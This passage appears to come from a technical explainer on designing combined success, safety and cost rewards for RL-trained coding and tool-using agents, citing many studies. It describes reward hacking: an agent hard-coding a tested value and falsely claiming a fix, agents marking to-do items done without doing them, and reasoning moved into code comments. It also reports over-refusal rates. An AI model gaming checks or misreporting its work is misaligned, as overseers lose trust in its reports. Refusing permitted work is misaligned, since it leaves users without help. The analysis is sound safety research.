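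The researchers also removed one part of the reward at a time. Without the "argument safety" term, Qwen3-8B's safety score rose from 84.1% to 90.3%, and its BFCL accuracy fell to 75.7%. The term therefore mainly helped the agent complete tasks, so developers can't rely on a reward term's name to predict its effect.

### Multiplying success by safety

Multiplying success by safety gives runs C and D the same score of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer D, the harmless failure. If the developer then subtracts the charge for money, C scores −0.05 and D scores −0.02, but D ranks higher only because it cost less. If the developer instead subtracts the charge from success before multiplying by safety, C scores 0 and ranks above D.

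For scores of 0 or 1, the product equals

$$\text{success} - \text{success} \times \text{violation}.$$

This is a penalty of 1 that applies only to successful runs. An agent that cannot fix the bug loses no points by also destroying the user's work. An attempt that is sure to fix the bug but has a 60% chance of violating the rule still has an expected score of 0.4, which is better than the 0 for stopping.

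OpenAI uses a product in which a good refusal can earn a positive score. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward, which the company used in training GPT-5:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

The helpfulness score $h$ and the safety score $s$ each range from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as clearly explaining why the model can't answer and offering a safe alternative. If run D's report earned $h = 0.3$, D would score 0.3 and C would score 0. Even then, an attempt that is sure to fix the bug would have a higher expected score than stopping, as long as its chance of a violation stayed below 70%.

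The safety score is graded, so minor violations lose less than severe ones. A response can therefore score higher by being more helpful but slightly less safe. For example, a response with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.6$ scores 0.54, while a fully compliant response with $h = 0.5$ scores 0.50. Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness within the limits of the safety policy, but multiplying $h$ by $s$ enforces those limits only if $s$ drops steeply enough when a response violates the policy.

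The test of this method compared two versions of a model, differing only in their safety training, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The version trained with the product reward was safer on requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, and about as safe as the other on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. The reward depends only on the prompt and the final response, which suits a chat model. But in an agent run like C, the closing message is helpful and harmless, so this reward would miss the overwrite.

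In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) calculate the reward for tool-using agents by multiplying checks on the output's format by a rule that depends on the type of request. For a sensitive request, the agent must ask the user for confirmation and obey the answer, which the training environment draws at random. An agent that stops after a "no" gets full credit, as does one that goes ahead after a "yes". For benign requests, however, the rule only checks that the agent made a valid tool call, not whether the call was useful.

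Multiplying many yes-or-no checks can also make rewards rare. If a run has to pass four independent checks and passes each half the time, only 6% of runs get a reward. In 60% of groups of eight, every run scores 0, so those groups give GRPO no learning signal.

Loye and colleagues compared RUBAS with fixed rules adapted from this reward. GLM-4.7-Flash lost almost all its ability to call tools in each of three training attempts with these rules, while training with RUBAS left that ability intact. Rare rewards may not be the cause, since a reward based on a single safe-or-unsafe verdict led to the same loss.

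### Limiting the violation rate

A developer may find it easier to say how many violations are acceptable than what each one is worth. A constrained MDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a book in 1999, takes such a limit as part of the problem. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, apply the definition to language models. With one violation signal $c_t$ and a limit $d$, the task is

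$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d.$$

The literature calls $c_t$ a "cost", but it has nothing to do with the money or tokens a run uses.

Suppose the limit is 10%, there is no discounting, and the agent can choose between behaving as in A and as in C. Always doing A scores 0.92. Doing C one time in ten scores

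$$0.9 \times 0.92 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.923,$$

and this policy also meets the limit. The best policy therefore uses up its whole allowance, destroying a user's work in every tenth run to save an average of 1.5 cents. A limit tells the agent how much harm is acceptable and gives it no reason to do less.

Discounting loosens the limit further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an overwrite on turn 40 counts as 0.68 of a violation, so a 10% limit would allow it in almost 15% of runs. A developer can avoid this by not discounting violations, even if they discount rewards.

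To solve a constrained problem, one usually turns the limit back into a penalty and lets the training software adjust its size. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected return and $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected sum of violations. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_c(\pi) - d\right),$$

where the penalty $\lambda \ge 0$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty and updating the penalty:

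$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\right).$$

With a limit of 10% and a step size $\eta$ of 0.5, the penalty rises by 0.1 when 30% of runs break the rule. It shrinks when fewer than 10% do.

When the agent chooses between A and C, the multiplier settles around 0.03, the penalty at which the two runs tie. If the agent could choose only between C and D, the multiplier would settle around 0.97. The multiplier is thus the penalty that the limit implies, and it depends on how much the agent gains from each violation.

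The best policy switches from always doing C to never doing it as the penalty rises past 0.03, so the penalty may swing back and forth during training. The violation rate averaged over all training steps can then meet the 10% limit even though the final policy breaks the rule far more often. The developer therefore has to test the final policy, and low limits take many runs to confirm. If 29 runs have no violations, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% takes 299 runs without a violation.

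### Averages and single runs

A limit on average harm does not control how the harm is distributed. An agent could meet a 10% limit by overwriting files on every task in one project and none in the other nine. The average is also the same whether the agent loses one minute of work in every run or 100 minutes in one run out of 100.

A limit on each run, such as destroying no more than ten minutes of work, allows the steady small losses but rules out the rare large one. The agent then has to track how much work it has already destroyed, so the state must include that amount, just as it must include the remaining time when a task has a deadline.

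A reward cannot guarantee that every run stays within a limit, because a trained policy still gives some probability to actions it rarely takes. The harness can enforce a limit directly, for example by refusing to write to any file that the user's editor reports as unsaved. This works however the agent was trained, as long as the editor's report is correct and every write goes through the harness.

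Chen and colleagues also intervene outside training. Their method learns from examples which regions of a model's internal activations correspond to unsafe text. Before the model writes each token, software checks the activations and shifts them back if they lie outside the safe region. The constrained MDP, by contrast, limits only an average. In tests against attacks that try to elicit harmful text, the method generally lowered the attacks' success without reducing the model's general knowledge. Detecting that a file write will destroy someone's work is a different problem, because the danger depends on the user's files as well as the model's text.

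### Putting safety strictly first

Under strict priority, a developer compares violations first, uses success to break ties, and uses resource cost to break any that remain. For the four reference runs, this gives the order A, B, D, C.

Giving safety strict priority is less useful for comparing policies. Two policies rarely have exactly the same violation rate, so success and cost rarely affect their ranking. An agent that fixes every bug but destroys a user's work once in a million runs would rank below one that always stops immediately. Strict priority therefore favours doing nothing, because any agent that writes to files carries some risk.

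The developer can solve this problem by treating all violation rates up to 0.1% as acceptable and comparing success only among policies that meet this threshold. This is again a constrained problem, and when success is equal, the policy with the lower resource cost ranks higher. The agent would therefore gain by replacing A with C in 0.1% of runs. To remove this incentive, the developer can compare violation rates again after success and before resource cost.

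The threshold also has to be a fixed number. Suppose the developer instead treats any two policies as tied on safety if their violation rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, and breaks ties by success. Consider three policies with violation rates of 0%, 0.08% and 0.16%, where the policies with higher rates are more successful. The 0.08% policy beats the 0% policy, and the 0.16% policy beats the 0.08% policy. But the 0% policy beats the 0.16% policy because their rates are too far apart to tie, so no policy is best.

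### Ranking runs with a judge

A developer can also ask a language model to rank whole runs. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, do this in MOSAIC, a training method for agents that use tools. The agent plans, can write an explicit safety check, and then acts or refuses. For each task it produces four runs, and a judge compares every pair to decide which run was safer and more appropriate. The reward is

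$$R = r_{\text{align}} + r_{\text{format}} - p_{\text{length}}.$$

A run's alignment score is the number of comparisons it wins, from 0 to 3, with half a point for a tie. The format score is between 0 and 2. The length penalty starts at 400 tokens per turn and grows by 1 for every further 400, so an 800-token turn reduces the score by as much as losing one comparison.

If the judge applied strict priority to the reference runs, A, B, D and C would score 3, 2, 1 and 0. But training maximises the average score. If these scores stayed fixed, an attempt that could end like A or C would average more than stopping (D) as long as the chance of destroying the user's work (C) was below two thirds. Training can therefore produce a policy that takes this risk instead of stopping, even though the judge ranks runs by safety first.

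Agarwal and colleagues argue that comparing pairs of runs captures differences that separate scores miss, such as whether an agent refuses immediately or only after it has begun to follow a malicious instruction. With Qwen2.5-7B, training on comparisons lowered the harm score on AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks, from 0.18 to 0.09, while training on separate scores lowered it only to 0.14. The training algorithm receives one number per run either way, so the gain must come from how the judge produces that number. A judge that scores runs separately could also distinguish early from late refusals, but it appears to have done so less reliably in this experiment.

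Training did not make every model safer. It made Phi-4 more useful but somewhat less safe. The model's refusal rate on benign tasks fell from 43% to 19%, but its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09, and the success rate of attacks that put malicious instructions in the user's prompt rose from 19% to 28%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking almost entirely stopped writing separate safety checks, possibly because of the length penalty, though its harm score barely changed.

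### Weights that imitate strict priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, shows how to build a priority order from a weighted sum. The goal is corrigibility, meaning that people can correct the agent or shut it down. In order of priority, the five terms reward the agent for waiting for human approval, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects and doing its task. The agent maximises

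$$U = \alpha_1 U_1 + \alpha_2 U_2 + \alpha_3 U_3 + \alpha_4 U_4 + \alpha_5 U_5,$$

with weights that decrease from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$. The task term $U_5$ must stay between $-B$ and $B$. To keep lower priorities from outweighing higher ones, Nayebi also requires

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5.$$

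In these conditions, $|c_{\min}|$ is the smallest penalty a real side effect can receive. With $B = 1$ and $|c_{\min}| = 0.1$, the weights 34, 30, 22, 21 and 1 are sufficient. If the smallest penalty were 0.001, $\alpha_4$ would have to exceed 2,000. A weighted sum can therefore reproduce strict priority only if violations have a minimum size and the task reward is bounded. A flat price per dollar spent can lower the reward without limit, so a developer who includes it in the task term must also cap spending.

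Nayebi proves the result for a single decision in which the agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Every optimal policy waits, tells the truth, keeps the off switch working and avoids side effects. Switching off is not optimal because the first term gives +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching off. But a coding agent that followed this rule literally would ask for approval before every command.

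The guarantee weakens if the agent learns the terms imperfectly. Nayebi bounds the probability of failure by a multiple of the combined error in learning and planning. For the weights above, this multiple is about 11, so a combined error of 0.01 allows failures in up to 11% of cases. Larger gaps between the weights reduce the multiple, but larger weights magnify errors in the terms they multiply. Nayebi states a similar bound for decisions over many steps.

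### Trade-offs that a weighted sum misses

Some reasonable policies never score highest, whatever penalty a developer chooses. The table compares an agent that edits files freely, one that checks some files first, and one that never touches an open file. Each score is success minus the penalty times the violation rate.

| Agent | Success | Violations | Penalty 2 | Penalty 2.5 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
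| Edits freely | 90% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Checks some files | 60% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Avoids open files | 40% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Neither of the other two agents is both more successful and safer than the agent that checks some files, but that agent is not the best choice at any penalty. The agent that edits freely is best when the penalty is below 2.5, and the agent that avoids open files is best when the penalty is higher than that.

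No penalty makes the agent that checks some files score highest, because it lies below the straight line connecting the two extreme agents on a plot of success against violations. At 10% violations, that line is at 65% success, while the agent is at 60%. For any given penalty, policies with equal scores also form a straight line, and the highest-scoring line that reaches an agent always passes through one of the extremes.

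If the developer may toss a coin before each run to choose between the two extreme agents, the mixture achieves 65% success with 10% violations, which beats the agent that checks some files. A weighted sum cannot single out this mixture either, because the mixture ties with both extremes at a penalty of 2.5. A 10% limit selects the mixture, or the agent that checks some files if mixing is not allowed. A developer may have good reason not to allow mixing, since half of the users would get an agent that destroys work in 20% of its runs.

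This shape also means a small change in the penalty can have a large effect. Raising it from 2.4 to 2.6 changes the best policy from one with 20% violations and 90% success to one with no violations and 40% success. Something similar may have happened when Jayarao and colleagues varied the penalty for translation and found that tool use always fell to about the same level.

### Reporting the parts separately

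Training needs a single number for each run, but an evaluation can report several. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) argue for reporting success, unsafe behaviour and over-refusal separately. They built 4,000 tasks in groups of four, with the same tools and workflow within each group. Each group contains an ordinary permitted task, an openly harmful one, one that looks risky but is permitted, and one that looks routine but requires a forbidden action.

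Most of the 17 systems tested were good at avoiding forbidden actions but poor at completing permitted tasks that looked risky. The last two columns combine the reported rates to show what a single score would not.

| System | Completes risky-looking permitted tasks | Safe on routine-looking forbidden tasks | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% | 64.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% | 70.2% | 40.4% |
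| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% | 78.3% | 59.9% |

Which system ranks first depends on the rule for combining safety and success. Multiplying the two rates puts the uncensored model first, although it failed the safety check on a third of the forbidden tasks. The plain average puts it less than a point behind Kimi K3. Kimi K3 ranks first under a 5% limit on unsafe behaviour, and Claude Opus 4.8 ranks first under strict priority. Readers who have both rates can apply any of these rules, but they can't recover the rates from the combined score alone.

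Over-refusal needs its own figure because tasks can fail for different reasons. Yang and colleagues count a failure as over-refusal only if the task was permitted, the agent held back, and a safe way to finish was still available. Run D is an ordinary failure if the agent stopped because it couldn't find the bug, but an over-refusal if it stopped because it mistakenly thought editing the file was dangerous. More training in debugging would help with ordinary failures like this one but do little to reduce over-refusal.

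To reduce over-refusal, Yang and colleagues trained a second model to revise an agent's reasoning before each action. With this addition, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the risky-looking permitted tasks, twice as many as before, and its safety on the routine-looking forbidden tasks stayed at 99.5%. But its safety across all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. The drop must have come from the kinds of task that the two headline figures do not cover.

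The same problem arises when an evaluation requires success and safety in the same run. For example, OpenAI's combined measure did not show GPT-5.6 Sol's slight decline in avoiding destructive actions.

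## Checking what a combined reward teaches

Whichever rule a developer chooses for combining success, safety and cost, they can test the resulting formula on paper before paying for any training.

### Testing the formula before training

The developer first ranks a few reference runs by hand, from most to least wanted, preferably before computing any scores, since the scores could influence the ranking. The developer then computes the scores and looks for pairs whose scores contradict the hand ranking. For example, a reward of success minus 0.2 per dollar minus 1 for destroying unsaved work ranks the reference runs A, B, D, C, as before, which is also a sensible hand ranking.

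Next, the developer searches for runs that score well with little effort. For each part of the reward, they ask how an agent could earn it with the least work, for example by doing nothing, editing the tests or calling every tool once. They can also instruct a strong model to maximise the score by any means, then read the resulting runs. In the repair task, this search might produce run E, in which the agent spends $0.12 hard-coding the one value that the test checks and then claims success.

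| Run, in hand-ranked order | Score | Score with a second, hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| A: fixes the bug | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| B: fixes it slowly | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| D: stops and says so | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| E: hard-codes the value | 0.976 | −0.024 |
| C: fixes it, destroys work | −0.050 | −0.050 |

E gets the highest score under the original formula. A hidden test with different values corrects the order, but D, E and C still score within 0.03 of each other, so training would barely distinguish an honest report from a fake repair. The developer could subtract 0.3 whenever an agent claims a repair that fails the hidden test. That penalty would also apply to honest mistakes, so, ignoring money, an attempt would need more than a 23% chance of success to score better on average than stopping. The developer should therefore compare the rankings again after each change to the formula.

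A formula can rank runs correctly and still favour the wrong policy, as with CARE-PO, so the developer should rank policies too. With this formula, an agent that behaves like A in nine runs out of ten and like C in the other averages 0.82, far above an agent that always stops.

### How group normalisation changes the weights

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can undo the developer's choice of weights.

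Suppose four runs all fix the bug without harm and cost $0.40, $0.45, $0.40 and $0.45. They score 0.92, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.91. The average is 0.915 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. Two successes and two failures that score 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of the same size, so training reinforces saving five cents as strongly as fixing the bug.

Such groups become more common as the agent improves. With eight runs per group, all eight succeed in 0.4% of groups at a success rate of 50%, but in 43% at a success rate of 90%. Likewise, at a success rate of 10%, all eight runs fail in 43% of groups, and in those groups the division strongly favours the failed run that used the fewest resources. This may contribute to the collapses in which agents stop calling tools.

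Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give a formula for the weights that training actually applies. If the developer writes weight $\lambda_k$ for a component with standard deviation $\sigma_k$ in the group, and the combined score has standard deviation $\sigma_S$, the effective weight is

$$\tilde{\lambda}_k = \lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}.$$

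It measures how far the advantage moves when the component changes by one of its own standard deviations. For the formula above, the effective weights differ greatly between the two groups:

| Component | Written weight | Effective weight, runs A to D | Effective weight, four clean repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Violation | 1 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Dollars | 0.2 | 0.37 | 1 |

This is why Cursor doesn't divide by the standard deviation when it trains Composer 2. When every run in a group is equally correct, the division would greatly magnify small differences in behaviour. Without the division, the four clean repairs have advantages of only ±0.005.

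Dropping the division can also go wrong. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The model used the correct format in 76.3% of test cases when trained with the division and 0% when trained without it, compared with 4.7% before training. Average accuracy was less than a point lower without the division.

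A plausible explanation is that the division had been amplifying the format reward in groups where all runs were equally correct. Without it, a format difference of 1 was small next to correctness differences of up to 6. Cursor wanted to avoid this amplification, but here the model apparently depended on it. A developer who drops the division should therefore check that each small component is large enough to have an effect without it.

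### Normalising each component separately

The division also hides how much better one run is than another. Suppose a run can earn one point for passing the tests and one for preserving the user's work. In a group of two runs, scores of 0 and 1 give advantages of −1 and +1, and so do scores of 0 and 2. The better run gets the same advantage whether it achieved one goal or both.

GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, normalises each component within the group before multiplying the results by the developer's weights and adding them up. It then normalises the sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more components does not make the updates larger. Before this last step, the group with scores of 0 and 1 has advantages of ±1, and the group with scores of 0 and 2 has advantages of ±2.

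Some differences between runs still disappear under GDPO. If three runs score 1, 1, 0 on one component and 0, 0, 1 on the other, the normalised scores are 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 and −0.71, −0.71, 1.41. With equal weights these cancel exactly, so every run gets an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues mention this case but state that GDPO gives the runs non-zero advantages.

For the four clean repairs, GDPO gives the money component advantages of ±1 and multiplies them by 0.2. The resulting ±0.2 is closer than ±1 to what the developer wrote. But it would also be ±0.2 if the runs differed by $5 instead of five cents, so the 0.2 weight no longer sets a fixed amount of reward per dollar. The batch step can also bring back the original problem. If nearly every group in the batch consists of clean repairs, the batch's standard deviation is about 0.2, and dividing by it restores advantages of about ±1.

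On the tool-calling test, GDPO reached 32.8% average accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO, averaged over five training runs. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.7 and 0.6 points. Liu and colleagues also trained models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME competition maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The untrained model had scored 29.8%, so GDPO mainly avoided the loss of accuracy that came with shorter answers.

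Even with separate normalisation, the model maximised the easier reward first. With both methods, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit.

Liu and colleagues got better results by changing the reward itself, giving the length reward only to correct answers so that a short wrong answer earned nothing. With GDPO, the larger model's AIME score rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. Under this condition, changing the weight on length also had the expected effect.

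*ParaAgent* normalises three reward components separately: the format of each step (weighted 0.25), the quality of the agent's plans (0.5), and the result together with the tools the agent found and used (1). The table compares this method with ordinary GRPO on the sum of the same rewards, using a 4-billion-parameter agent.

| Measure | Sum first | Normalise first |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, tasks completed | 47.0% | 49.7% |
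| ToolBench, reference tools found | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| API-Bank, tasks completed | 14% | 24% |

Summing the rewards first favoured finding the right tools over finishing the task. The ten-point gain on API-Bank is only five of its 50 tasks, so the ToolBench comparison, with 765 tasks, is more reliable.

*ParaAgent* scales its reward for plans by the quality of the final answer, because a consistent plan can still leave out a tool the task needs. This condition again mattered more than the normalisation. Removing it lowered ToolBench completion from 49.7% to 40.6%.

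### Separate advantages for reward and violations

Normalising each component separately still leaves the developer to choose the weights. Constrained GRPO, the method of Girgis and colleagues, combines separate normalisation with Lagrange multipliers that adjust during training until violations reach a chosen limit. With reward $R_i$ and violation signals $C_{k,i}$ for run $i$, the advantage is

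$$A_i = \lambda_R\,\frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R} - \sum_k \lambda_k\,\frac{C_{k,i} - \bar{C}_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1.

In the reference runs, success is the reward and C's overwrite is the only violation. The normalised successes of A, B, C and D are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, and their normalised violations are −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 and −0.58. The advantage is the weighted success minus the weighted violation, so with both weights at 0.5, C and D each get −0.58. If violations are too frequent and the multiplier on violations rises to 0.6, the success weight falls to 0.4. C's advantage then falls to −0.81 and D's rises to −0.35.

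Combining the scores before normalising makes the multiplier's effect harder to control. If the developer subtracts the violation with a multiplier of 1, success and violation each have an effective weight of 0.87 in this group. Raising the multiplier to 4 increases the violation's effective weight by only about a fifth, to 1.06, but reduces the weight of success to 0.26. In groups without violations, success keeps its full weight of 1. The higher multiplier therefore mainly weakens what the agent learns about success from groups that contain violations.

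Girgis and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with a 1% limit on stepping into lava. When they combined the scores before normalising them, violations fell almost to zero and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When they normalised the scores separately, violations rose towards the limit. They count the rise as an improvement because the agent follows its specification. A developer who wants as little harm as possible would prefer the near-zero result, or should set a lower limit.

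They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path, aiming for 99% compliance with each of three safety rules. The overall score for a scene is 0 if the car breaks a safety rule.

| Training method | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | Stays on the drivable area, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| GRPO on the overall score | 0.612 | 0.381 | 80.0% |
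| Equal fixed weights, separate normalisation | 0.490 | 0.370 | 66.1% |
| Multipliers, scores combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
| Multipliers, separate normalisation | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |
| PPO with multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |

Normalising the components separately with badly chosen weights made the model much worse than before training. This is a problem for methods that aim to make all components count equally, such as *MO-GRPO* (2025), which rescales each reward by its variance. Training directly on the overall score also hurt performance, probably because breaking any rule wiped out the signal from the rest of the drive.

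The multipliers helped, but no method met the 99% target for staying on the drivable area. Girgis and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original constrained objective. The final multiplier is a weight on normalised scores, so a developer can't convert it into dollars per violation.

When every run in a group breaks the rule, the violation signals are also all equal, so they contribute nothing to the update, however large the multiplier is. If an agent overwrites unsaved work in 95% of runs, all 16 runs in a group of 16 will include this violation 44% of the time.

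*SafeDojo* (2026) applies Constrained GRPO to robot arms that must avoid obstacles. To prevent real collisions during training, it simulates the robot's actions with a video-prediction model, and a second network estimates the probability of contact at each step. The violation signal is the average of the 16 highest probabilities in a run. The multiplier follows the usual update with a limit of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, so an average signal of 0.4 in a group raises the multiplier by 0.01.

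In simulation, the trained robots completed 53.3% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.0% for the best earlier method. When the obstacles were in new places, the two methods were almost equal, at 49.6% and 49.5%.

The multiplier's starting value still needed tuning. On one task, starting it at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 gave collision-free success rates of 38%, 58%, 48% and 26%, respectively. Training used only 20 to 100 updates, which left little time to correct a poor starting value. Keeping the multiplier fixed at 0.3 gave 46%, two percentage points less than letting it adapt from the same value.

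The chosen model's signal averaged 0.10, below the limit of 0.2. But the limit applies to predicted contact in generated video, and *SafeDojo* notes that meeting it doesn't establish that the robot meets the original constraint in use. In the main simulation test, about 11% of all attempts completed the task but involved a collision.

### Ranking runs by Pareto dominance

A different approach avoids adding up the components at all. One run dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, put all runs that no other run dominates in rank 1. They remove these, put the runs that are now undominated in rank 2, and so on. With $N$ ranks, a run in rank $\rho$ gets the advantage

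$$A = N - \rho + 1 + \beta\,(\hat{r} - 0.5).$$

The value $\hat{r}$, between 0 and 1, measures how the run's weighted score compares with those of other runs of the same rank. Since $\beta$ is at most 1, the developer's weights affect only the order within a rank.

Ranking makes the scale of each measure irrelevant, but it can produce a bad order. Suppose we rank runs A to D on success, violations and money. A dominates B because A is cheaper and otherwise equal. Nothing dominates C or D, because each is cheaper than A. So A, C and D share rank 1, and B is alone in rank 2. With $\beta = 1$, the run that destroyed the user's work gets an advantage of at least 1.5, while the slow but harmless repair gets 1. No choice of weights can change this. A developer would have to rank only the runs without violations and score violations separately.

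Li and colleagues used two measures, correct answers and few tool calls. Their full method, ParetoPO, also has an earlier stage that adjusts the reward during training. The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500.

| Method | Correct answers | Tool calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO for correct answers only | 77.8% | 2.1 |
| OTC | 74.0% | 1.3 |
| ParetoPO without ranking | 77.0% | 1.0 |
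| ParetoPO | 80.0% | 0.9 |

The ranking added three points, but the weights still mattered when they were extreme. Putting 80% of the weight on making few calls lowered accuracy to 71.5%, while accuracy stayed between 78.2% and 80.0% when its own weight was between 40% and 80%. These agents make about one call per problem, so the results provide little evidence about runs of 40 turns.

### Signs of a reward going wrong

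None of these methods can detect that a reward is measuring the wrong thing. During training, the developer should log each component separately, before weighting, because the total can rise while an important component falls. Averages can also hide problems. When Liu and colleagues trained with GRPO on maths, the average length score stayed almost perfect after step 400, but the longest response in each batch grew sharply and correctness declined.

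| Sign | Documented case | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| An easy component rises while the main one falls | Length and correctness, Liu and colleagues | Give the easy reward only to successful runs |
| A component does not improve at all | Format reward without the division, Liu and colleagues | Increase its scale or normalise it separately |
| A supporting score rises without more success | Tools found, *ParaAgent* | Normalise separately, and make the supporting reward depend on the outcome |
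| A multiplier nears its maximum but the agent misses the target | Drivable area with scores combined first, Girgis and colleagues | Normalise separately, and check that groups contain both safe and unsafe runs |
| Invalid tool calls become more common | Cursor's discarded runs | Score these runs as failures |
| Tool calls fall towards zero | OTC-PO with a 27-billion-parameter model | Charge only where the agent succeeds without the tool |

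Logs cover only what the developer chose to measure, so the developer also has to read sampled runs. A useful sample includes some random runs, the highest-scoring runs, and those in which two reward components disagree most. While monitoring Composer 2's training, Cursor saw the model begin to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments. At other times the model used no tool except the terminal. Cursor responds to such habits by adding rewards for the behaviour it wants.

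The length penalty may explain the comments, since it weights thinking tokens and tool-call tokens separately, and code edits are tool calls. If 1,000 tokens of reasoning add 1 unit to the penalty's input as thinking but only 0.3 as part of an edit, the model can reduce its penalty by writing its reasoning in code comments. If this is the cause, the developer should weight both kinds of token equally. A separate penalty for long comments could also discourage useful ones.

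Using only the terminal may be harmless, since a terminal can read, search and edit files. It becomes a problem if the other tools have protections that the terminal lacks, such as a check for unsaved edits before writing. The developer should then apply the same check to terminal commands. A reward for using a variety of tools would only encourage unnecessary calls.

Cursor also penalises the model for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. An agent could avoid this penalty by finishing the items, but also by marking them as done without doing the work or by never writing a list. The developer therefore needs to log how many lists the agent writes and check some of the items marked as done against the work.

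Correcting the reward may not remove a habit that every run in a group now shares, just as an agent that never searches can't learn that searching helps. If it doesn't, the developer has to resume from a version of the model saved before every run shared the habit, or add runs without the habit to the group.

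## Goals that a sum of rewards cannot express

Hidden tests, separate normalisation and the other remedies so far rest on the assumption that some reward would rank policies as the developer wants. In 2004 Richard Sutton stated the general form of this assumption as the reward hypothesis, according to which everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Some goals cannot be expressed this way, however the reward weights are tuned.

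### The conditions for the reward hypothesis

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a preference between lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible history, and every policy produces a lottery. For the hypothesis to hold, the preference has to meet five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

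Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the developer prefers one or is indifferent between them. A company does not have a complete preference if its security and product teams disagree about whether an agent that deletes a log file in 1% of runs is better than one that always takes ten minutes longer, and it has no way to settle the disagreement.

Transitivity rules out preferences that form a circle. The earlier rule that treated violation rates within 0.1 percentage points as tied breaks transitivity, because each of three policies lost to another. Judges who compare runs in pairs can also produce circles. *LEMUR* (2026) notes that some preference models allow circles and train a policy directly on the comparisons instead of on a scalar (single-number) reward.

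Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. A limit on the violation rate, as in a constrained MDP, can make preferences break this rule. Suppose a developer accepts violations in at most 10% of runs. An agent that always stops, like run D, ranks above one that behaves like C in 20% of runs, which exceeds the limit, and like A in the rest. Now suppose a fair coin toss before each run decides whether to replace the agent with one that always behaves like A. The first mixture succeeds in 50% of runs. The second succeeds in all of them and has violations in 10%, which is within the limit, so it now ranks higher.

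Continuity means that if A is better than D and D is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as D. The break-even chance of ending like C was 9.4% with the earlier penalty of 10 for destroying the user's work, and it falls to about 0.09% with a penalty of 1,000.

Giving safety strict priority violates continuity. The gamble is better than D if it has no chance of C, since it is then simply A, but any chance of C, however small, makes it worse than D. No probability of C makes the gamble and D equally good, so no finite penalty can reproduce this preference. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives this proof for any outcome so bad that no chance of it is acceptable.

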